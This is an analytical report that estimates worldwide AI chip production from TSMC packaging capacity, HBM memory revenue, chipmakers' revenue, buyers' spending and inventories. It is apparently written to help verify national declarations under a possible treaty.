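TSMC's revenue provides a rough check that does not rely on equipment orders. Advanced packaging brought in about 10 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce, or about $12.2 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS wafer at $12,000 or $17,000, depending on the version. At those prices, 645,000 wafers would have brought in $7.7–11.0 billion, leaving some revenue for TSMC's other kinds of advanced packaging. The mistaken total of 840,000 would have brought in $10.1–14.3 billion, which is most of the packaging revenue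 at the lower price and exceeds it at the higher one. This makes 840,000 unlikely, but the check is too imprecise to distinguish 600,000 from 690,000.

### Capacity and output

A state would declare its output, which may be lower than its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in early 2025, so the difference was probably small then. From the second quarter, as TSMC added machines, they used 83 to 86 per cent. The remaining capacity over the year was about 84,000 wafers. Other designers used some of it and the rest stood idle, but an analyst cannot tell how much was idle.

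A single capacity figure also hides differences in supply between versions of the packaging process, because not every machine can handle every version. TSMC uses CoWoS-S for older Nvidia chips and for many of Nvidia's competitors, and CoWoS-L for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI notes reports that stocks of CoWoS-S were building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still short.

A wafer that TSMC has processed may not produce a full set of saleable chips. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of CoWoS-S packages work, and a somewhat lower share of CoWoS-L packages. The packages then have to be tested. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that Rubin, the next generation, could take up to seven times as long. If testing falls behind, packaging output can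 rise for months before the number of finished chips does.

An analyst should therefore treat capacity as an upper limit on what an honest state would declare. If a state declared 560,000 wafers for 2025 against an estimated capacity of 645,000, idle machines could explain the difference. They would be a poor explanation for a declaration of 400,000, because customers were waiting for capacity and TSMC had a strong incentive to keep its machines running.

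Customers were still waiting for TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2026, so output that year was probably close to capacity. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, quoted TSMC's chief executive on the tight capacity in July, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply.

### CoWoS in late 2026

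In late 2026, one estimate put TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the year at over 106,000 wafers a month, and another put it at over 130,000. The lower estimate was roughly in line with the 90,000 to 110,000 that SEMI Vision had forecast for the year's end.

| Origin of the estimate | What it covers | 2026 (wafers a month) | 2027 (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | All companies, at year-end | 160,000 | 270,000 |
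| Industry estimates cited by TrendForce | TSMC | Over 106,000 | 227,000 |
| China Times | TSMC | Over 130,000 | 200,000 |
| DIGITIMES | Demand at TSMC, yearly average | Not given | 180,000 |

The second and third rows come from coverage of the same news, a possible rise of up to 20 per cent in CoWoS prices. Tom's Hardware used figures TrendForce cited, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* used figures from the newspaper China Times. For 2026, the China Times figure is more than a fifth higher.

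The two figures may not measure the same thing. If 106,000 wafers a month is the average for 2026, the total is about 1.27 million wafers, close to the 1.3 million that TrendForce, again quoting institutional investors, gave for TSMC that year. If 106,000 is instead the rate at the end of the year, and the rate rises steadily from 70,000, the total is only 1.06 million. A year-end rate of 130,000 gives 1.2 million on the same assumption. A reasonable range for TSMC in 2026 is therefore 1.05 to 1.3 million wafers, 60 to 100 per cent more than in 2025.

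### Packaging outside TSMC

Adding other companies' packaging capacity to TSMC's can also count the same wafer twice. CoWoS has two main steps. First, a machine places the logic dies and memory on a wafer. Then the packager attaches the pieces cut from that wafer to substrates. TSMC does the first step for some wafers and pays ASE to do the second, so those wafers are included in both TSMC's capacity for the first step and ASE's capacity for the second.

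UBS gives figures for only the first step. It expects ASE's capacity to grow from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 70,000 at the end of 2027, when it expects TSMC to have 180,000 and Amkor 20,000. DIGITIMES also expects 20,000 for Amkor but only 45,000 for ASE, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

DIGITIMES also forecasts that customers will need 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like packaging from ASE and Amkor in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure, which implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026. An analyst who counted only TSMC's wafers would miss roughly 7 per cent of the world's CoWoS-type wafers in 2026 and about 18 per cent in 2027.

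The 85,000 wafers also show how far capacity and use can differ. In 2024, DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for 204,000 wafers in 2026. Either the two companies expanded more slowly than expected, more than half of the capacity stood idle, or the two figures cover different work.

Much of the packaging moving to ASE and Amkor is for CPUs rather than AI chips. Because TSMC's lines are full, orders for two server CPUs, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, are going to these contractors. CPUs are also taking CoWoS capacity at TSMC. An analyst therefore cannot simply apply the 87 per cent share from 2025 to later years, and will need a separate estimate of the wafers used for CPUs.

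More AI chips will use packaging other than CoWoS. DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 per cent of them. The other 3.7 million would not appear in TSMC's CoWoS figures. Amazon, for example, plans to package some of its Trainium 3 chips with Intel's EMIB process from the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use EMIB for a TPU in 2028.

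### Estimating the HBM market

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron publish their total revenue and sometimes give HBM's share of it.

Epoch AI starts with one company and scales up:

HBM market = (SK Hynix's DRAM revenue × HBM's share of that revenue) ÷ SK Hynix's share of the HBM market

SK Hynix said HBM made up roughly 30 per cent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 per cent in the fourth. The company's share of the HBM market comes from Counterpoint. Suppose SK Hynix earned $10.5 billion from DRAM in the fourth quarter and had 56 per cent of the HBM market. Its HBM revenue would be $4.2 billion, and the whole market would be $7.5 billion, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for that quarter.

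Together, small errors in the two percentages could easily make the estimate for a single quarter wrong by 10 per cent. If HBM was 42 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue and the company's share of the HBM market was 53 per cent, that market was $8.3 billion. If the figures were 38 and 59 per cent, it was $6.8 billion.

Micron's reported HBM revenue provides a second starting point. It was more than $1 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2025, grew by nearly half in the third and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth. Epoch AI divides these figures by Micron's market share in the same way, then uses whichever company's figures are more informative for each quarter.

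| Estimated HBM market | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year | Micron's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn | $18bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn | $35bn |

Epoch AI's yearly totals are within about 2 per cent of Micron's estimates of the market, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI used Micron's totals to keep its quarterly figures consistent, so the agreement with Micron is weaker evidence than it looks. Micron also has to estimate its competitors' sales, although it should know the market well as one of only three large suppliers.

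Epoch AI has more confidence in its yearly totals than in any single quarter's figure, but using the quarterly figures is still better than dividing the yearly total by four. An even split of the 2025 total would give $8.75 billion a quarter, which is 35 per cent too high for the first quarter and 22 per cent too low for the last. It would also hide the fall in early 2025, which followed a rush of Chinese buying before new US export controls.

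Finally, the analyst has to convert dollars into memory stacks, because a state would declare stacks. At an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, a 36-gigabyte stack like those in Nvidia's B300 costs $540, so the $11.2 billion spent in the last quarter of 2025 would buy about 21 million stacks. If the price were 10 per cent lower, the same money would buy about 23 million. Older stacks have less memory and different prices, so the analyst also needs to know the mix of stack types.

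### HBM in late 2026

HBM sales continued to grow in 2026, but a shortage of ordinary DRAM made the SK Hynix method much less reliable. SK Hynix earned $55.3 billion from DRAM in the third quarter, 43 per cent more than in the second, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Higher prices, especially for the DRAM it sold to American cloud companies, caused much of that increase.

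Counterpoint found that HBM revenue had nearly doubled by the third quarter while its share of all DRAM revenue had fallen, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期*. This increase must be from a year earlier, because total DRAM revenue grew by only about a quarter from the second quarter, so a near doubling of HBM revenue over that period would have raised its share. Nearly doubling Epoch AI's figure of $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025 gives an HBM market of just under $19 billion, or about a tenth of all DRAM revenue.

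SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40 per cent of its DRAM revenue in late 2024. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that the company had about 50 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. An analyst who put that share and the old 40 per cent into the formula would get an HBM market of $44 billion for the third quarter, more than twice the other estimate of $19 billion. The formula gives $19 billion only if HBM is about 17 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue.

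Market shares can also go out of date quickly. SK Hynix had 58 per cent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but Samsung's share then rose by 12 percentage points to 33 per cent in the second quarter. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, attributes these figures to Counterpoint. An analyst who used SK Hynix's first-quarter share to estimate the size of the second-quarter market would have underestimated it by 14 per cent.

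Counterpoint and TrendForce agree closely about the wider DRAM market. For the third quarter, Counterpoint put Samsung's share at 38 per cent, SK Hynix's at 29 and Micron's at 21, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). TrendForce put the shares at 37.8, 28.7 and 20.6 per cent. But both firms can start from the memory makers' published revenue, so their agreement does not confirm either firm's estimate of HBM, which the memory makers do not consistently report.

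Because HBM prices were also rising, a doubling in HBM revenue does not mean that the companies made twice as many stacks. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary DRAM and by 15 to 20 per cent for all DRAM including HBM, which implies an even larger rise for HBM. An analyst who divided fourth-quarter revenue by the third quarter's price would overestimate the number of stacks.

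## Estimating chip numbers from sellers' revenue and buyers' spending

Companies that sell finished AI chips report their revenue, so an analyst can estimate how many chips they sold by dividing that revenue by an average selling price. By this method, Nvidia sold about 4.1 million data-centre AI chips in its fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Uncertainty about prices alone means the true number could be from 3.5 million to 4.7 million. Estimates based on buyers' capital spending are much less precise, but they use the buyers' accounts rather than the seller's.

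Nvidia's reported revenue is a more independent check on a declaration by Taiwan than TSMC's, because Nvidia would have to mislead its investors and American regulators for its accounts to match a false declaration. As with TSMC's accounts, an analyst still has to allow for chips made in Arizona and for changes in inventory.

### From Nvidia's revenue to chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025 was $115.3 billion. Of this, $102.3 billion was "compute" revenue, and the rest came from networking equipment that connects the chips. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure when estimating Nvidia's sales.

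Compute revenue includes some software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion. Subtracting them leaves $100.3 billion for hardware.

The analyst then has to divide the hardware revenue between chip generations, using what Nvidia's managers said on earnings calls. Nvidia reported $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation, in the last quarter of the year. China accounted for about 13 per cent of revenue, or $13 billion, mostly from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The remaining $76.3 billion came from the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory.

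The last step is to divide each amount by a price. The table uses Epoch AI's price ranges, with the geometric mean of each range as the middle price.

| Fiscal 2025 | Revenue | Price range | Chips at low price | Chips at middle price | Chips at high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $76.3bn | $25,000–32,000 | 3,052,000 | 2,706,000 | 2,384,000 |
| H20 | $13.0bn | $10,000–15,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,066,000 | 867,000 |
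| Blackwell | $11.0bn | $33,000–42,000 | 333,000 | 296,000 | 262,000 |
| Total | $100.3bn | | 4,685,000 | 4,068,000 | 3,513,000 |

Uncertainty about price alone therefore produces a spread of almost 1.2 million chips, about 15 per cent either side of the middle estimate. The spread would be closer to 10 per cent either side if the errors in the three prices were unrelated, but a mistake such as using server prices would shift all three prices in the same direction.

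The other steps affect the total less. Epoch AI assumes that software and cloud services were between 1 and 4 per cent of compute revenue, and the total varies by about 125,000 chips across that range. Raising the H20's share of revenue from 13 to 15 per cent adds about 93,000 chips. Each of these differences is around the top of Baker's range for a serious violation, though it would be a small error in market analysis.

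The H20 made up 13 per cent of the revenue but 26 per cent of the chips. Dividing all the revenue by the H100's price would give 3.6 million chips, 13 per cent too few.

### Choosing a price

Nvidia sells some chips on their own and some inside complete servers, which cost more per chip. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. Dividing the $76.3 billion by $24,000 gives 3.2 million chips, and dividing it by $34,000 gives 2.2 million.

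The right price is closer to that of a bare chip than to that of a complete server. By one estimate from 2023, complete servers brought in only about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, because companies such as Dell and Super Micro assembled most of the other servers. Epoch AI sets its price range a little above the reported chip prices to allow for Nvidia's server sales. It also adjusted the range to fit a total that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for H100s and H200s sold, so that total is not a fully independent test of the estimate.

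The choice is harder for Blackwell because Nvidia's customers mostly buy it in racks of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. That price includes networking, which Nvidia counts separately, and parts that other companies supply, so Epoch AI uses the lower range in the table.

Large buyers also get discounts. According to SemiAnalysis, the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, pay 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers buy a share *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, the average price is:

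average price = full price × (1 − *hd*)

If half the chips are sold at 10 per cent off, the average price is 95 per cent of the full price. An analyst who divided the seller's revenue by the full price, taken from a small buyer's invoice, would count about 5 per cent too few chips. Let *h* be the share of chips sold at a discount and *d* the discount. Epoch AI calculates that a hyperscaler buying at the discount gets (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies, or about 3 to 6 per cent more.

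### Changing products, dies and dates

Prices are least certain when a new product arrives. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, including nearly $20 billion from Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If all $20 billion came from GPUs, Nvidia sold 400,000 at an assumed price of $50,000 each, or about 286,000 at $70,000. Nvidia's compute revenue also includes sales of the Vera CPU on its own.

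Analysts also need to check what Nvidia counts as a unit. Huang said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but he was counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so it had shipped 3 million packages. If a state declared packages and an analyst mistook Huang's figure for a count of packages, an accurate declaration would appear to leave out half the chips.

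A declaration would probably cover a calendar year, while Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Epoch AI converts between the two by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This gives Nvidia data-centre revenue of about $187 billion for calendar 2025, compared with $194 billion for fiscal 2026. The $7 billion difference arises because fiscal 2026 includes most of January 2026 instead of most of January 2025, when sales were much lower. After subtracting networking revenue, the difference is equivalent to roughly 140,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each.

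Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April states that the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 will have 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue for that quarter will therefore be nearly 8 per cent higher than in a normal quarter if weekly sales don't change.

### The calculation in 2026

Compute revenue, the starting figure for the estimate, has become harder to find. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion and networking revenue of $14.8 billion for the quarter to April, but announced that it would change the breakdown. In August, Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the next quarter without separating compute from networking. The revenue table in its quarterly filing divides data-centre revenue by type of customer instead.

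An analyst can estimate compute's missing share of data-centre revenue from earlier quarters, but that share fell from 87 to 80 per cent in the year to April 2026. Suppose it was still 80 per cent in the quarter to July, software and cloud services were 2 per cent of compute revenue, and nearly all the hardware was the B300, the latest version of Blackwell. At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $38,000 to $49,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold between 1.42 and 1.84 million chips. If compute's share was between 76 and 82 per cent, the range widens to between 1.35 and 1.88 million.

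Both ranges are too high if Nvidia raised its prices in 2026 to cover the rising cost of memory.

### Chips that companies make for themselves

Until recently, Google kept all its TPUs and rented out computing time on them, so they have no market price. But Google buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design, orders the chips from TSMC and reports its revenue from AI semiconductors.

Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in its fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November. Broadcom said custom AI chips made up around 65 per cent of this, or $13 billion, and networking the rest. Epoch AI attributes about 90 per cent of the $13 billion to Google, or about $12 billion spent on TPUs.

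Epoch AI estimates the price from a bill of materials, adding up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI thinks the margin is about 60 per cent, but it could be as low as 50 or as high as 65. The TPU v7, the newest chip in the estimate, costs about $5,000 to make, so its price would be about $10,000 at the lowest margin and $14,300 at the highest.

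The estimate depends even more on the mix of models. At Epoch AI's middle prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e TPUs, 2 million v5p TPUs or 1 million v7 TPUs. Epoch AI estimates a total of roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, but it bases the mix largely on conversations with experts and analysts, which an outsider cannot check.

From 2026, some TPUs will belong to companies other than Google. Anthropic placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom for the v7, which would buy 1.75 million chips at $12,000 each. But Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU computing in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that this would power only about 600,000 v7 chips. The orders may include complete racks or deliveries after 2026, so an analyst should not estimate the number of chips by dividing the value of the orders by the price of a chip.

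There is no comparable supplier revenue for Amazon's Trainium chips, so Epoch AI first estimated their number from the size of data centres. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that two sites serving Anthropic held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana and 320,000 in Mississippi at the end of 2025. To estimate Amazon's total, it assumed that these sites held 70 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips.

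Even if the count at the two sites were exactly right, those assumptions would allow a total from 1.35 to 2.46 million. Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean either that they had been delivered or that they were running.

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its server CPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips brought in 25 to 40 per cent of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8–1.3 billion. At prices of $10,000 to $20,000 each, that revenue corresponds to between 40,000 and 130,000 chips. The estimate for 2024 is more reliable because AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue had passed $5 billion that year.

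Chinese companies vary widely in what they publish. Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. Excluding small chips for other uses, Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of those sold were AI chips, at an average price 26 per cent higher than in 2024. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would therefore have overestimated the number of AI chips sold by 26 per cent.

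Epoch AI has no suitable revenue figure for Huawei, so it relies on other analysts' estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had also used logic dies from TSMC, so an analyst would need to know which chips a Chinese declaration was meant to include.

Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Trainium. All these estimates are in its *AI Chip Sales* dataset, where the upper end of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower end.

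### What buyers spend

Hyperscalers report their capital spending every quarter, but not how much of it goes on AI chips. Microsoft and Meta are the most useful cases because they rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13 per cent. Those shares of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue equal $41 billion and $25 billion, or 37 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending and 35 per cent of Meta's. Excluding networking, the chips and the servers sold with them probably made up about 30 per cent of capital spending.

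These percentages are not independent of Nvidia's figures, and they are partly circular because Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 per cent after looking at Meta's capital spending. At 11 per cent, the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI data centres.

An analyst with only Meta's accounts might reasonably assume that 25 to 40 per cent of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending went to Nvidia. That gives $18–29 billion, so the top of the range is 60 per cent above the bottom, even before any uncertainty about chip prices. By comparison, Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025 is published, and removing software and cloud services adds only about 3 per cent of uncertainty. If Nvidia's reported sales to Meta were a fifth too low, they would come to 28 per cent of Meta's spending, which is within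 the assumed range and so would not look suspicious.

The percentage also differs between companies. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and Google's includes data centres full of TPUs. Oracle leases its buildings, so most of its capital spending goes on computing equipment. Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller cloud companies, so those chips appear in the smaller companies' accounts.

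Nvidia's disclosures about its customers do little to connect its sales with particular buyers. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 16 per cent of revenue, or about $15 billion. It does not name the customer, which could be a server maker buying for several cloud companies. Customers based in Taiwan, where many server makers have their headquarters, accounted for $27 billion of revenue.

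The new breakdown by type of customer is more useful, but Nvidia has to estimate who the final buyers are when it sells through server makers. The categories can also change. In May 2026, Nvidia put its hyperscale revenue for fiscal 2026 at $106 billion. In August, it raised that figure to $124 billion after moving one unnamed company into the category. If nothing else changed, that company bought about $18 billion of equipment that year, including $8.4 billion in the last quarter.

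### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI also publishes a dataset on who owns the world's AI chips. It estimates that five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) own about 60 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, is probably the next largest owner, and the developer xAI has at least 3 per cent. About a quarter belongs to smaller cloud companies and other owners for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

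According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the dataset assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than the developer that uses them. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations. The two measures usually give similar ratios between chips, but a treaty would have to specify one.

The dataset could help inspectors decide which companies to visit. It is less useful for checking a production total, because Epoch AI gets most owners' figures by dividing up its estimate of Nvidia's sales. Any error in that estimate also affects those figures.

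CoreWeave is an exception, because Epoch AI starts from the company's own disclosures. In 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts, enough for 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s, which use more power. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimates it installed about 247,000 GPUs that year. The 90% interval, from 237,000 to 258,000, looks too narrow, since CoreWeave could easily have bought a different mix.

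Smuggled chips are the hardest to assign to an owner. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. Nvidia's revenue includes these chips, so they should not distort an estimate of production, but the buyers in its records are not the companies that now have the chips.

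## Reconciling the estimates along the supply chain

Each AI chip uses a fairly predictable amount of logic wafer, packaging capacity and memory, so an analyst can compare estimates for different stages of production. Suppose the known AI chips needed only 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that memory makers sold in a year. Another company may have bought the rest, a buyer may have stored it, one of the estimates may be wrong, or a plant may have made chips that nobody counted.

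The comparison works fairly well over a whole year, but in a single quarter a timing error can be larger than the remaining discrepancy between the estimates. Even the yearly figures could miss several hundred thousand chips.

### The balance

The calculation starts from two equations:

chips made = chips sold + increase in unsold chips

parts made = chips made × parts per chip + residual

The residual is the supply the known chips do not account for. An analyst testing a declaration would use the declared number of chips instead of an estimate, and any chips the state left out would make the residual larger. The analyst would have to test several states' declarations together because parts cross borders. SK Hynix, for example, makes memory in South Korea for chips that TSMC packages in Taiwan.

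US export policy already calls for a similar calculation. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a license to sell Nvidia's H200 to China requires evidence that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

Epoch AI calculates the balance for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, using three formulas to convert chips into parts:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

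CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

"Chips per wafer" means the number of chips one wafer could supply if every die worked, so for a chip with two logic dies it is half the number of dies on the wafer. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it.

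### One chip worked through

Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the logic dies cost $900, the memory $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. Failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each working chip, though this could range from $420 to $1,700.

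An analyst can estimate physical quantities from these costs. If a 4 nm wafer costs $18,500, then $900 for two dies implies about 41 working dies per wafer. If a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, then $1,100 per package implies about 15.5 packages per wafer. The memory costs about $15 per gigabyte.

The packaging yield follows from the cost of failures. The parts and packaging for one attempt cost $4,900, so if failures add $1,000 to the cost of each working chip, about 83 per cent of attempts succeed. The low and high failure costs imply yields of about 92 and 74 per cent.

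| Needed for 100,000 working B200s | 92% packaging yield | 83% packaging yield | 74% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 109,000 | 120,000 | 135,000 |
| Logic wafers | 5,300 | 5,900 | 6,600 |
| CoWoS wafers | 7,000 | 7,800 | 8,700 |
| 24-gigabyte HBM stacks | 870,000 | 964,000 | 1,081,000 |
| HBM spending | $313m | $347m | $389m |

The true yield was probably towards the high end by late 2025, since Blackwell packaging had problems early in production and then improved.

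A wrong packaging yield changes all the quantities by the same proportion, so comparing them with one another will not reveal the mistake. A state could exploit this by declaring working chips as scrap. If a plant started 120,500 packages and 92 per cent worked, it would have about 110,900 chips. By declaring a yield of 83 per cent, the state could hide almost 11,000 of them, and the figures for wafers, packages and memory would still agree. Inspectors would need test records or the scrap itself to detect this.

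### Allowing for time

A chip sold in May contains parts made in the winter. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 14). It also assumes that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale and that the memory is used at that point.

A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns ten-thirteenths of the logic wafers, or 77 per cent, to the quarter before the sale, along with two-thirds of the packaging and memory. If Nvidia sold 100,000 B200s between April and June at the 83 per cent yield, about 4,500 of the 5,900 logic wafers and 5,200 of the 7,800 CoWoS wafers would count towards the first quarter.

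The analyst should measure demand at the same point in production as supply. Epoch AI estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which depends on shipments, so it counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it. It estimates CoWoS supply from packaging capacity, so it counts a package when the package enters the packaging line.

The lag is uncertain. Epoch AI's method uses 10 weeks for logic, but its FAQ for the same dataset gives 12, and a separate Epoch AI analysis uses 16. The figures may differ partly because some are measured from an earlier point in fabrication.

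These choices affect percentages more than wafer counts. With the 16-week lag, the four designers used about 12 per cent of 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers, or 384,000 to 420,000. With the 10-week lag, their share was about 10 per cent, but the $7.0 billion that Epoch AI estimates for logic would still buy 370,000 to 400,000 wafers at $17,500 to $19,000 each. An analyst testing a declaration should therefore compare wafer counts rather than percentage shares.

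### Chips that nobody has bought yet

An estimate based on sales misses chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 valued its inventory at $21.4 billion, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials, $8.8 billion unfinished products and $8.8 billion finished products.

Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so to convert a write-down into a chip count, the analyst has to divide by production cost, not selling price. Nvidia's export-control losses are a good test of this method. When the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of the chip's production cost (an implied $2,700 to $3,200) and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that press reports gave. Dividing by the selling price of $10,000 to $15,000 would have given only 127,000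 to 190,000 chips.

The agreement supports Epoch AI's estimate of the H20's total cost, but not its estimates for each part, since an overestimate for memory could cancel out an underestimate for packaging. The agreement is also weaker evidence if the reporters got their number by dividing the same write-down by someone else's cost estimate.

Leaving out the H20s would make an honest declaration look too high. Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the written-down chips equalled nearly two quarters of sales. The year in which they are counted also depends on whether the state declares wafers or finished chips. Epoch AI assumes that 9 per cent of the chips were complete by the end of December 2024, and another 38 per cent by the end of February. With a lag of about two months between finished wafer and finished chip, Taiwan would declare most of these chips for 2025 but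 nearly half of their wafers for 2024.

Finished products are harder to convert into chip counts when the accounts do not identify them. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.4 billion of the $8.8 billion in finished products. The remaining $6.4 billion would be about a million B200s if it was all AI chips, but only 700,000 to 800,000 if AI chips made up 70 to 80 per cent of it. Many of them were probably B300s, which have 50 per cent more memory and cost more, so the actual number of chips should be lower.

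Reconciling the estimates also requires an assumption about what share of unfinished products had reached the packaging line and so used CoWoS capacity and memory. Epoch AI assumes 70 per cent, with a range from 55 to 82. A separate Epoch AI analysis assumed half.

AI chip stocks are even harder to estimate from AMD's inventory, because it includes many server CPUs. Epoch AI assumes that between 15 and 70 per cent of the inventory relates to AI chips, so the $2.5 billion of finished products that AMD held in March 2026 could include between $375 million and $1.75 billion of AI chips. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished products, because most of them later became chips sold in the first quarter of 2026 and would otherwise be counted twice.

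Google and Amazon do not report stocks of finished AI chips, because outside partners handle production. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate the parts used at the end of 2025 by projecting how many chips would follow in early 2026. For Google, it estimated 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

### When a residual means something

The HBM residual in the fourth quarter of 2024 is the best example of one that matched a real event. The four designers accounted for about 64 per cent of the estimated supply that quarter, and the other 36 per cent was worth $2.65 billion. Epoch AI links the residual to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect in December.

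SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about 7 million stacks to China that month. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, 16-gigabyte stacks would have cost $1.3–1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the residual. Stacks of 24 gigabytes would have cost $2.0–2.5 billion, or most of it. Epoch AI prefers the smaller size because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses 16-gigabyte stacks.

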